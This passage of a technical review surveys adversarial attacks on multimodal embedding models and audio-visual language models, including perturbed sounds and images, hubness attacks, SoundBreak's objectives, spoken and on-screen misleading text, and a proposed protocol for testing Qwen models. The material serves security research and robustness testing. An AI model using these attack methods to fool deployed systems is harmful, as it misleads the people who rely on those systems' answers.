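Two generators that take ImageBind vectors as input were also vulnerable. With the image budget at 16 levels, 64 per cent of the pictures that BindDiffusion made from altered images showed the attacker's target, while only 42 per cent of those it made from clean images showed the original subject. For PandaGPT, which turns a vector into text, Zhang, Jha and colleagues moved thermal images towards the caption "A criminal with a gun". A language model judged about two thirds of the resulting descriptions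 unsafe (the paper gives both 64 and 68 per cent), compared with none for the clean images. For sound, the evidence on generators consists of individual examples. In one, a recording of a barking dog was moved closer to a caption about a classical concert until the generators treated the recording as a concert.

### Attacks without the target's gradients

Perturbed images transferred well between related encoders. ImageBind's image encoder started from a vision-transformer version of CLIP, and images made on OpenCLIP-ViT, a public model of the same type, always reached their target on ImageBind. AudioCLIP descends from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and images made on a related public model succeeded on it 88 per cent of the time. Images made on one family succeeded on the other only 0 or 1 per cent of the time. Images optimised on both public models at once succeeded on ImageBind 100 per cent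 of the time and on AudioCLIP 90 per cent of the time. The AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained checkpoint, and the images did not transfer to the finished model.

All of these tests altered images. The models are related through their image encoders, so the results don't show whether a perturbed sound would transfer from one joint embedding model to another.

An attacker who can only query the model can use random search, keeping changes that raise the similarity to the target. This fooled image classification with ImageBind in 98 per cent of cases after about 19,000 queries on average. The search stopped at a similarity of 0.26, close to that of a genuine match, but almost no images generated from the resulting embeddings showed the target. After 100,000 queries the similarity reached 0.37, and 38 per cent of the generated images showed the target. The similarity an attacker needs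 therefore depends on the system built on the embedding.

Random search fooled Amazon's Titan embedding, whose weights are secret, on 30 per cent of images. Starting the search from images optimised on public models raised this to 42 per cent, at a cost of about 108 dollars per 100 images. The test used only 50 images.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues also tested defences, again on images only. JPEG compression cut the success rate from 100 per cent to 5 on ImageBind and 27 on AudioCLIP. When they included a differentiable approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, success under compression rose to 88 and 94 per cent respectively. A second defence compares an image's vector with those of altered copies, such as blurred or flipped ones. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for clean images, 0.37 for the original illusions and 0.78 for the JPEG-resistant ones, whose range overlapped with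 that of the clean images.

### CrossFire aims at a target in the same medium

Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, change the target. Their attack, CrossFire, first converts the attacker's caption into the medium under attack, using Stable Diffusion to make a picture or Stable Audio to make a sound. It then moves the altered file's vector towards the vector of this synthetic file. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling, and for vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one

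$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2-2\,a\cdot b$$

so minimising it is the same as maximising cosine similarity.

The conversion helps because vectors from the same medium lie closer together. In ImageBind, a real photo of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to a synthetic picture of one and 0.29 to the caption "A huge tiger". A vector near the synthetic picture should therefore be more like the genuine inputs to a generator trained on image vectors.

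Dou and colleagues tested 100 files from each of four image datasets and two sound datasets. The target was "A huge tiger" for images and "A tiger is barking" for sounds. An attack on a sound counted as successful if a classifier choosing among ten animals labelled BindDiffusion's picture "a tiger", or if PandaGPT's text contained the word "tiger". These are the success rates in per cent on the sounds of AudioCaps, with ImageBind as the encoder:

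| Audio budget | Pictures, adversarial illusion | Pictures, CrossFire | Text, adversarial illusion | Text, CrossFire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 12 | 27 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 87 | 14 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 76 | 94 | 51 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 96 | 72 | 89 |

CrossFire's advantage is largest at 0.01, but every sound has the same target, so the result could partly reflect how easily these generators produce tigers. With a target that names two things, "A dog is playing ball", CrossFire's success on images at 16 levels was only 56 per cent for pictures and 14 per cent for text. The AudioCLIP results also need checking, because CrossFire's picture success and similarity scores match those for ImageBind to two decimal places at every budget, which is very unlikely for two different encoders.

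Dou and colleagues' black-box test also used only images. They optimised the attacks on ImageBind and ran the generators with OpenCLIP. At 16 levels, CrossFire succeeded on 92 per cent of pictures and adversarial illusions on 50 per cent.

Six defences did little against CrossFire, even though the attack was not designed to get around them. JPEG compression lowered its picture success from 98 to 91 per cent, whereas in the earlier tests compression nearly eliminated the illusions on ImageBind. The two studies used different tasks and targets, so it's unclear whether CrossFire is harder to remove. The only defence tested for sound was a diffusion model that removes noise, which lowered picture success from 94 to 89 per cent.

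### A moved vector and a fooled system

In both studies, the classifiers, search systems and generators received only the altered input. So the results show how far an attacker can move one stream's vector, but not whether a system that also has the intact picture gives a wrong answer.

Suppose a system averages the two vectors and picks the closer caption. The clean picture of the dog lies at $v=(0.6,0,0.8)$, so its similarity is 0.6 to "a dog barks" and 0 to "a siren". The similarities below use the plain average because rescaling it to length one would not change which caption is closer.

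| Sound | Its vector | Sound alone, dog / siren | Averaged with picture, dog / siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$ | 0.80 / 0 | 0.70 / 0 |
| Weak attack | $(0,\,0.28,\,0.96)$ | 0 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.14 |
| Strong attack | $(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)$ | 0 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| Attack on the average | $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ | −0.60 / 0.80 | 0 / 0.40 |

The weak attack succeeds completely against the sound alone and fails against the average. In general, with $\tilde a$ the altered sound's vector, the attack on the average succeeds when

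$$\tilde a\cdot(t_{\text{siren}}-t_{\text{dog}}) \;>\; v\cdot(t_{\text{dog}}-t_{\text{siren}})$$

so the altered sound has to favour "siren" by more than the picture favours "dog", which here is 0.6. The last row of the table shows why a tester should optimise the combined score. The sound there is as close to "a siren" as in the strong attack, but the optimiser has also moved it away from "a dog barks". The objective of Zhang, Jha and colleagues has no term for that.

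Their published averages give a rough estimate of when an altered sound would outweigh a clean picture in ImageBind. A photo's similarity to its own label exceeds its similarity to a random one by about $0.29-0.09=0.20$. An altered sound's similarity to its target label was 0.11 at a budget of 0.005, 0.28 at 0.01 and 0.78 at 0.05. The picture should therefore usually outweigh the sound at 0.005, the two should be roughly balanced at 0.01, and the sound should easily outweigh the picture at 0.05. Giving the picture more weight doesn't help much, since it would need nearly four fifths of the total to withstand the attack at 0.05, and the sound would then contribute little on clean clips. The photos and sounds come from different datasets, so this estimate is only a guide to which budgets a real test should cover.

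When a system averages the sound and picture embeddings and compares the result with captions, CrossFire may be a weaker attack than one that targets a caption directly. CrossFire moves a bark's embedding towards that of a synthetic siren, and a siren's similarity to its own caption is probably low, as it is for most real sounds in ImageBind. The average might then still match the picture's caption, even though the attack would fool a generator given only the sound. Testers should try both synthetic sounds and captions as targets.

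### Newer attacks and newer models

Work since these studies has mostly extended them, still with one altered input at a time. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, make one file appear in the results of many searches. Their target is the average vector of a sample of queries $Q$:

$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{f_t(q)}{\|f_t(q)\|}$$

The embeddings of a query and its correct image are so far apart that one image near this average can outrank the correct image for many queries. An image optimised on 100 random captions became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the natural image that ranked first most often did so for 102. The method also works on sound. For example, it made a search for "Soothing jazz tunes" return a recording of a barking dog.

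*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares ImageBind with two similar models. LanguageBind aligns every medium to a fixed text encoder, and UniBind aligns them to class descriptions written by a language model. The paper uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The figures are per cent accuracy on ESC-50, which has 50 classes of environmental sounds, and on ImageNet photos.

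| Model | Sounds, clean | Sounds, 2/255 | Sounds, 8/255 | Photos, clean | Photos, 2/255 | Photos, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 57.1 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 73.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| LanguageBind | 94.7 | 10.9 | 0.7 | 75.4 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| UniBind | 70.6 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 82.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

LanguageBind recognises clean sounds far better than ImageBind, but at the largest attack budget both fall below the 2 per cent expected from guessing, so better alignment on clean data gave almost no protection. Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable. Their figures support this for three-dimensional point clouds, where UniBind's accuracy fell to zero at the smallest budget, but not for sounds, on which all three models kept slightly more accuracy than on photos. *RLBind* (2025), which proposes a way to train these models against attacks, also found that LanguageBind's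 accuracy on video fell from 42.74 to 0.13 per cent at a budget of 4/255.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) defend against attacks by passing each image through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it with some randomness. They do this ten times and take a majority vote over the results. On ImageBind, the defence cut the share of generated pictures showing the attacker's target from 62 per cent to 0. The original subject appeared in 43 per cent, about the same as for clean images without the defence.

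They also attacked through the autoencoder for 3,000 steps, and every attempt failed, with most similarities below 0.19. This is better evidence than a test against an attacker unaware of the defence, but it isn't conclusive. The attacker had to reach a similarity of 0.8, although successful attacks without the defence averaged 0.52. They attribute the failures to the autoencoder disrupting the flow of gradients, but this may mean only that the attack was weak. A natural next step would be to average the gradient over many random draws. The experiment covers only images, so it doesn't show whether the defence works for sound.

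*Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025) introduces Meta's PE-AV, which is trained on about 100 million pairs of sound and video with synthetic captions and, unlike ImageBind, aligns sound directly with text. These changes may widen the margin by which the right caption outscores the others on a clean stream, so an attack on the other stream would need a larger budget to succeed. Measuring that margin on clean clips is an easy first step for any new model.

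*WAVE* (2025) takes its embeddings from a multimodal language model. If that model processes a clip's sound and picture together, altered sound can also affect the picture's contribution, and the averaging calculation doesn't apply. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) puts text, images, video and sound in one space by building on two published models, Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen2.5-Omni, without changing their weights. There seems to be no published attack on any of these three newer systems. Qwen2.5-Omni is one of the models that Hussain and colleagues attacked through the sound, so their noise would be a natural starting point for testing Fusion Embedding.

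## Testing omni-modal language models

In an omni-modal model, an altered soundtrack passes through an audio encoder and then the layers of a language model before it affects the answer. Hussain and colleagues attacked each of these stages through the sound alone. Theirs seems to be the most detailed gradient attack on such models. Their January 2026 preprint covers VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. The version published at the ACL conference in July adds a fourth model and simulates room acoustics, and its highest success rate is still 96 per cent.

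### One sound for every clip

The perturbation lasts ten seconds, and the attacker repeats it for longer soundtracks. After adding it, Hussain and colleagues divide the mixture by its largest absolute value to fit the range from −1 to 1, which also changes the volume of the original recording. A tester who copies the method should apply the same division to the clean clips, or some of the measured damage may come from the change in volume.

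The search starts from a recording of ringing bells, clipped to the budget, because the finished noise then sounds more natural than if the search starts from random values. The formula in the paper's main text steps along the plain gradient, but the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each sample's gradient by its recent typical size, so every sample moves about equally far per step, much as in PGD. The step size is 0.0001, so a sample needs about 3,000 steps in one direction to get from 0 to a budget of 0.3. A full run takes 20 to 25 GPU-hours.

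They optimised the noise mainly on AVQA, whose videos come from VGGSound and whose questions often require both sound and picture. They then tested it on 2,000 questions each from AVQA and Music-AVQA, the benchmark of musical performances. In a third test, AVSD, the model describes a home video in its own words, and a language model (gpt-oss-20b) judges whether the description is correct by comparing it with reference captions.

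### The six objectives

The encoder objective is the cosine formula from the first section, averaged over the audio tokens. It needs only the audio encoder and the layer that converts its output into tokens for the language model.

Three objectives interfere with attention. Let $A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and let $\mathcal{T}_v$ be the set of video tokens. The total attention on the video is

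$$S_v=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}_v}A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

One objective minimises $S_v$, so that the model uses the picture of the dog less. Another maximises the same sum over the audio tokens, so that it uses the altered bark more. The third pushes every attention pattern towards a random one.

The hidden-state objective moves the language model's internal vectors away from their clean values. Let $h_{l,i}$ be the clean vector of token $i$ in layer $l$, and $\tilde h_{l,i}$ the same vector when the sound is altered. The attack minimises their average similarity over $L$ layers and $N$ tokens:

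$$\min_\delta\;\frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,i}\cos\big(\tilde h_{l,i},\,h_{l,i}\big)$$

The output objective lowers the probability of the right answer $a^\star$, which has $m$ tokens, to the question $q$. It is the only one of the six that uses the right answer:

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\big(a^\star_j\mid a^\star_{<j},\,x_a+\delta,\,x_v,\,q\big)$$

The combined attack adds all six terms with equal weight. Their scales differ greatly, since a cosine lies between −1 and 1 while the attention sums run over every layer, head and token. The attention terms therefore probably contribute most of the gradient.

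### Results on VideoLLaMA2

The table gives success rates in per cent for noise optimised on AVQA for 150 passes through the training clips. The last column converts SI-SNR into an energy ratio.

| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | SI-SNR | Energy of the noise relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | −1.77 dB | 1.5 |
| Less attention to video | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | −1.02 dB | 1.3 |
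| More attention to sound | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.33 dB | 0.9 |
| Random attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.05 dB | 1.0 |
| Hidden states | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.56 dB | 0.9 |
| Output | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | −11.48 dB | 14.1 |
| Combined | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | −6.23 dB | 4.2 |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that encoder-space attacks dominate and that the audio encoder is the critical weak point. Their figures for longer runs of the output objective don't support the ranking:

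| Training clips | Steps | Passes | Success on AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 121 | 36.76% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 | 64.07% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 372 | 87.00% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 10.27% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 2.16% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 78.82% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 | 93.15% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 1.93% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 20 | 73.64% |

With 500,000 steps, the output objective does better than the encoder objective and nearly as well as the combined attack. The 10.27 per cent result in the main comparison is an outlier in its own series, because a run with half as many clips and fewer than half as many steps did more than three times as well. Hussain and colleagues mention that success depends on random initialisation, so a fair ranking of the objectives would need several runs of each.

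The noise is universal only within one kind of material. On Music-AVQA, no noise made on AVQA succeeded more than 13.80 per cent of the time. The model is still vulnerable on music, because encoder noise made on Music-AVQA succeeded 89.07 per cent of the time there, though only 2.30 per cent on AVQA. Even the 13.80 per cent overstates the harm. The combined noise turned about 11.1 per cent of all Music-AVQA answers from right to wrong but lowered accuracy by only 5.7 points, so it must also have turned about 5.4 per cent from wrong to right. Most likely the noise was changing answers the model was unsure of.

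The AVSD success rates overstate the effect of the noises. Three noises made on Music-AVQA had almost no effect on AVQA, with success rates of 2.0 to 2.3 per cent, yet they were counted as successful on 22 to 31 per cent of AVSD descriptions. A slightly different description of the same video can change the judge's ruling, and the preprint has no second run on clean clips to measure how often that happens. Perhaps half of the reported AVSD success comes from this variation rather than from the noises.

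### What happens inside the model

Hussain and colleagues measured the average attention score per token in VideoLLaMA2. On clean clips it was 9.01 for sound and 15.50 for video. The encoder attack changed these scores to 13.55 and 13.96, and the attack that suppresses attention to the video changed them to 14.03 and 13.49. Although the two attacks shifted attention by nearly the same amount, the encoder attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the other 19 per cent. The encoder attack therefore probably succeeds more because of the content of the altered audio tokens than because of the attention they receive.

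The combined attack raised the score for sound to 29.23 and lowered the score for video only to 13.30. In a language model of this kind, each token draws only on the tokens before it. If the video tokens come first, altered sound can't change how the model represents the picture, and the damage can only come through the audio tokens and the question and answer tokens after them. In CAV-MAE's joint layer, by contrast, altered sound reaches the picture's tokens directly.

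Restricting an objective to some of the 28 layers gave the following success rates on AVQA, in per cent.

| Objective | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–18 | Layers 19–28 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attention to video | 2.25 | 27.92 | 2.20 | 18.72 |
| Hidden states | 32.85 | 2.90 | 2.62 | 15.13 |
| More attention to sound | 39.75 | 11.98 | 2.04 | 56.21 |

Attacking all layers together is substantially more successful only for attention to sound, although Hussain and colleagues state the advantage without that limit. For the other two objectives, attacking the best subset of layers was far more successful than attacking all of them, probably because the extra layers add gradients that push the noise in unhelpful directions. A tester who averages over the whole network could therefore underestimate an attack's success by half.

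The model remained confident when it was wrong. Its confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words it wrote, averaged 0.93 on clean AVQA clips and 0.85 under the combined attack, counting only successful attacks. The attack that raises attention to sound caused the largest drop, 0.22. Flagging low-confidence answers would miss most of the failures.

### Loud noise and the missing control

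The four budgets run from 0.3 to 1.0 of full scale, which is 5 to 17 times the budget of 0.06 that Tian and Xu used on waveforms. The combined noise has about four times the energy of the original soundtrack. In the clip of the barking dog, a listener would hear the noise over the dog.

In their abstract, Hussain and colleagues report a success rate of up to 96 per cent and say that attacks can succeed at low distortion, meaning an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR above 0 dB. The 96 per cent attack meets neither condition, with an LPIPS of 0.14 and an SI-SNR of −6.23 dB. Of the attacks that meet both, the most successful raises attention to sound and has a success rate of 56.21 per cent. At 0 dB the noise is as loud as the recording, so people could still notice a "low distortion" attack. The preprint includes no listening test.

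In a separate comparison with the encoder objective, success was 49.2 per cent at a budget of 0.3, 51.89 at 0.7 and 73.51 at 1.0. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving, after 209 to 265 passes. The main result for the same objective, 89.12 per cent after 150 passes, is higher than all three. The preprint doesn't give the budget for that result, so it could come from the remaining budget of 0.5 or from a luckier run. The budget also determines how much of the initial bell recording is cut off, so each budget starts the search from a different sound. That may explain why a larger budget doesn't reliably help.

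Hussain and colleagues report no control with unoptimised sound, such as the bell recording itself. Their short runs that started from the bells reached about 2 per cent, which suggests that a loud bell does little harm. The output-objective noise had nine times the energy of the encoder noise and did far less damage, so loudness can't explain the 89 per cent. But both comparisons involve some optimisation, and the loudness of the short runs is unknown. The reversed-noise control described earlier would be a cleaner test and need no new optimisation.

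### Accuracy below chance

The combined attack reduced accuracy on AVQA from 95.6 to 3.9 per cent. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. No run used a silent soundtrack, so the accuracy from the picture alone is unknown, but it is almost certainly above chance and therefore above 3.9 per cent. The attack that raises attention to sound left accuracy at 41.0 per cent. Without the picture-only figure, it is unclear whether the model still benefited from the sound or was misled by it.

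Accuracy this low is odd for one fixed noise. If the noise made the model choose option C every time, the model would still be right on about a quarter of the questions. To score much lower, it has to avoid the right answer on each question separately or write something that matches none of the options. The second explanation seems simpler, because the encoder attack pushed accuracy down to 11.0 per cent even though its objective never uses the right answer. The high confidence scores don't rule this out, because a model can assign high confidence to a sentence that answers a different question.

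If the model names the wrong animal, the altered bark has overridden the picture of the dog. If the model writes irrelevant text, the noise has broken its output, and the result shows little about how it weighs sound against picture. A tester can distinguish the two cases by counting answers that match no option and by comparing the probabilities the model gives to only the answer options.

### Success rates that don't match the accuracies

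The appendix to the preprint gives accuracy under every attack, so the consistency check from the section on controls can cover all seven rows.

| Objective | Accuracy implied by the success rate | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 0.104 to 0.148 | 0.110 |
| Less attention to video | 0.777 to 0.821 | 0.920 |
| More attention to sound | 0.419 to 0.463 | 0.410 |
| Random attention | 0.791 to 0.835 | 0.910 |
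| Hidden states | 0.811 to 0.855 | 0.795 |
| Output | 0.858 to 0.902 | 0.850 |
| Combined | 0.038 to 0.082 | 0.039 |

On AVQA, the reported success rates of the encoder and combined attacks are consistent with the reported accuracies. Three other attacks are off by 0.8 to 1.6 points, which a different sample or a second run could explain. The attack that suppresses attention to the video and the one that randomises attention are off by 7 to 10 points. The appendix also gives the 0.036 drop for the video objective as an AVQA result, which confirms that mismatch. If the accuracies are right, these two success rates can be at most 8.4 and 9.4 per cent, about half the reported 18.72 and 17.24. On Music-AVQA, the figures for all seven attacks are consistent. The main results hold up, but the weaker objectives can't be safely compared with one another.

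### Are the Qwen models robust, or was the attack weak?

Hussain and colleagues also optimised noise on the Qwen models. With the output objective, noise made on the same model it attacked succeeded 5.10 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.40 per cent on Qwen3-Omni. Several details suggest that the attack was weak, so these low rates may not show that the newer models resist attacks on the sound well.

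- The output objective needed long runs to work on VideoLLaMA2, and the preprint has no comparable runs on the Qwen models.
- Noise made on VideoLLaMA2 did almost as well on the Qwen models as noise made on those models, at 4.61 and 3.62 per cent. With about 2,000 questions the margin of error is about one point, so access to the model's own gradients gave no measurable advantage.
- They ran VideoLLaMA2 in full precision to keep the gradients through the audio preprocessing stable, but ran the Qwen models in mixed precision to save memory. Their code also replaces any undefined gradient with zero. If undefined gradients were common on the Qwen models, many audio samples would hardly have moved.

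They optimised the stronger encoder objective on the Qwen models too, but report only how far the encoder's output moved. The similarity to the clean output fell to 0.50 for VideoLLaMA2, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.93 for Qwen3-Omni. The noise optimised on Qwen3-Omni changed the output of every other encoder in the test more than it changed Qwen3-Omni's. That resembles a symptom of obstructed gradients, where a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. However, similarity scores from different encoders aren't strictly comparable, and 0.93 could be a large change for an encoder that gives similar vectors to all sounds. Measuring the similarity between two unrelated clips in each encoder would give a baseline for judging these scores.

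Work on Qwen2-Audio, an earlier model that takes sound but no video, also suggests that robustness is less likely. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports that attacks using one universal noise succeeded at consistently high rates without access to the language model. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial background noise significantly degraded such models' answers. These models had no picture to fall back on, so Qwen3-Omni might still do better.

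Experiments with misleading speech rule out the remaining possibility, that the Qwen models hardly use the sound and any attack on it would therefore look weak.

### Misleading speech

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, add misleading words to the audio alone, spoken by a synthetic voice. The term "typographic" comes from attacks that put a misleading written word into a picture, such as the label "horse" on a photo of a cat. The attacker needs no gradients and no access to the model, and anyone listening at the default volume would hear the words. The attack is a spoken version of the mismatched soundtrack, one of the controls recommended earlier.

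For each question, the attack mixes a short sentence naming a randomly chosen wrong answer into the soundtrack and repeats it for the length of the clip. On MMA-Bench, which has 49 object labels and separate questions about what is visible and what is audible, the sentence has the form "This is an object of cat." On WorldSense, which has multiple-choice questions about video with sound, the sentence states one of the wrong options as the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

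| Model | Picture questions, clean | Picture questions, with speech | Sound questions, clean | Sound questions, with speech | WorldSense, clean | WorldSense, with speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68 | 63.83 | 46.60 | 34.46 | 48.71 | 24.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.88 | 86.93 | 57.39 | 47.39 | 55.72 | 24.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.58 | 93.16 | 59.93 | 48.78 | 59.70 | 36.21 |
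| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.25 | 96.49 | 94.96 | 84.27 | 69.27 | 37.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.11 | 96.96 | 94.98 | 92.71 | 67.13 | 51.74 |

On WorldSense, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni wrongly answered at least half of the questions they had got right on clean clips, so they clearly use the sound. A general tendency to ignore the soundtrack therefore can't explain the success rates of 5.10 and 4.40 per cent under optimised noise, although the questions in the two studies differ.

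Questions about the picture most directly test whether a clean picture protects the answer. On these questions, Qwen2.5-Omni lost about a sixth of its correct answers and Qwen3-Omni about a sixteenth, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than one in a hundred. So a voice that contradicts a visible object rarely changes the stronger models' answers. On questions about sound, where the picture helps less, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost about a ninth of its correct answers.

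WorldSense also seems to test whether a model treats a spoken answer as help from the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never accepted the voice's label for a visible object, but it gave the attacker's answer to 43.41 per cent of WorldSense questions, compared with 9.53 per cent by coincidence on clean clips. The WorldSense questions are also harder, and a model may be more likely to accept a suggestion when it is unsure. Chen and Ghadiyaram don't separate these explanations. To do so, testers could run the same questions with a voice that describes the wrong scene without mentioning an answer.

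Their experiments include the kind of controls that SoundBreak lacks, and the results show that the damage comes from the meaning of the words. Random noise and unrelated speech changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on WorldSense by less than a point. Naming only the letter of a wrong option lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 5.89 points, reading out the option lowered it by 28.83, and a misleading sentence written by another language model lowered it by 37.78.

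PandaGPT, the generator built on ImageBind, gave the attacker's answer to fewer than 1 per cent of MMA-Bench questions. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition, not robustness, and its accuracy supports their explanation. It answered only 13.12 per cent of the sound questions correctly on clean clips. The added voice still cut its accuracy on picture questions from 28.75 to 18.54 per cent, so the sound interfered with its answers even though the model couldn't follow the words.

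In a test of how audible the added speech has to be, 16 people rated 30 videos at several volumes. At a volume factor of 0.05, they did not notice the voice in 77.3 per cent of ratings, and the share of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers that matched the attacker's rose from 18.3 to 21.9 per cent. At 0.25, they noticed the voice in 69.6 per cent of ratings but understood every word in only 4.3 per cent, and 32.3 per cent of the model's answers matched the attacker's. At the default factor of 2, they noticed the voice every time, and 54.7 per cent of the answers matched.

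The result at 0.25 is more convincing evidence than the result at 0.05 that the model responds to speech people can't follow. The rise at 0.05 is under four points, which is smaller than the difference between set-ups at the default volume (54.7 per cent in this experiment and 60.57 per cent in the main one).

### Altering only the picture

Chen and Ghadiyaram also left the sound intact and put the misleading words on the screen. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched the attacker's choice.

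| Model | Picture questions, speech | Picture questions, on-screen text | Sound questions, speech | Sound questions, on-screen text | WorldSense, speech | WorldSense, on-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24.27 | 50.34 | 34.93 | 46.17 | 60.57 | 73.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.43 | 5.80 | 6.23 | 10.23 | 48.33 | 49.82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.76 | 2.60 | 6.69 | 12.21 | 43.41 | 56.72 |
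| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 2.60 | 32.18 | 41.01 |

On-screen text misled the models more often than speech in all twelve comparisons, even on questions about the sound. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy on the sound questions fell by 12.21 points, and the same share of its answers matched the text, so nearly every lost answer seems to have gone to the attacker's choice. This suggests a clean soundtrack protects these models less than a clean picture does. However, text and speech have no common scale of strength, and quieter speech or smaller lettering would change every figure.

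Legible text also differs greatly from a small change to the pixels. Published gradient attacks on video mostly target models without sound. Wen (2025), in *A Survey on Security Threats and Defenses for Audio-Visual Models*, lists FMM-Attack, which targets Video-ChatGPT, among others. The nearest evidence for models that take both sound and video comes from *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, which attacked the video, left the sound intact, and found the language models less vulnerable than CAV-MAE. Hussain and colleagues took their encoder objective from attacks on image encoders in vision-language models, so a tester could apply it to Qwen3-Omni's video encoder with little new code. There seems to be no published gradient attack on the 2026 Gemini models, whose weights are secret.

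### A stronger test of the Qwen models

A tester has to be sure that the attack on an omni-modal model is strong enough before comparing the model with a fusion network. Per-clip noise is the better starting point because it is stronger. If a run of 300,000 steps takes 20 to 25 GPU-hours, the optimiser makes about four steps per second. A thousand steps on each of 200 clips would then take about 14 GPU-hours, plus any extra time for full precision. The margin of error with 200 clips is about seven points, which is small enough to tell 5 per cent from 50.

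The tester should select questions that the model answers correctly with a silent soundtrack, such as which animal is in the clip. If the model answers wrongly once adversarial noise is added to the soundtrack, the noise has either overridden a picture that was enough to answer the question or broken the output. Questions about the sound, such as whether the dog is barking or growling, belong in a separate set. For both sets, the tester should take the option the model gives the highest probability, which avoids random wording and answers that match no option.

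The attack should combine the encoder and output objectives for each clip, with budgets of 0.002, 0.01 and 0.03. If noise at 0.03 fails, the tester can raise the limit to 0.3, the smallest limit used in SoundBreak, where a competent attack ought to succeed. Logging the share of undefined gradients at each step would show whether numerical errors are blocking the search. As a positive control, the tester can replace the optimised noise with a voice that reads out a wrong answer. If the voice changes half of Qwen3-Omni's answers and optimised noise at the same energy changes 5 per cent, the optimiser has failed to find a perturbation that is known to exist.

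## Testing whether attacks made on audio-only models reach systems that also see

An attacker who can't compute gradients through a system such as Qwen3-Omni may still be able to make adversarial noise on a speech recogniser or a sound classifier and use it against that system. These audio-only models are smaller, many are public, and optimising noise on them takes no video. For the attack to transfer, the noise has to disturb the sound's representation in a model it wasn't made on, and the disturbed sound has to outweigh a clean picture.

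Whether the noise disturbs the second model depends largely on what the two models share. They may contain the same encoder, or have separate encoders that learnt by the same method, or have neither in common. These pairs would make natural tests:

| Attacker's audio-only model | System that also sees | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| BEATs, a public sound encoder | VideoLLaMA2 | The encoder |
| Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser | Whisper-Flamingo, which adds lip video to Whisper | The encoder |
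| HuBERT, the speech model that AV-HuBERT extends | AV-HuBERT | The pretraining method |
| PANN, a convolutional network trained on labelled sounds | VideoLLaMA2 | Neither |

### Measuring transfer

A success rate for transferred noise means little without a floor and a ceiling. The floor $s_0$ is the success rate of the same noise played backwards. The ceiling $s_W$ is the success rate of noise optimised directly on the system that also sees. If the transferred noise succeeds at a rate $s_T$, the share of the possible damage that carries over is

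$$\rho=\frac{s_T-s_0}{s_W-s_0}$$

In a hypothetical test, reversed noise flips 4 per cent of the correct answers, transferred noise 30 per cent and white-box noise 80 per cent, so $\rho$ is (30 − 4)/(80 − 4), or 0.34. This ratio is meaningful only if the white-box attack is strong. If that attack flipped only 5 per cent, the denominator would be one percentage point, and $\rho$ could take almost any value by chance.

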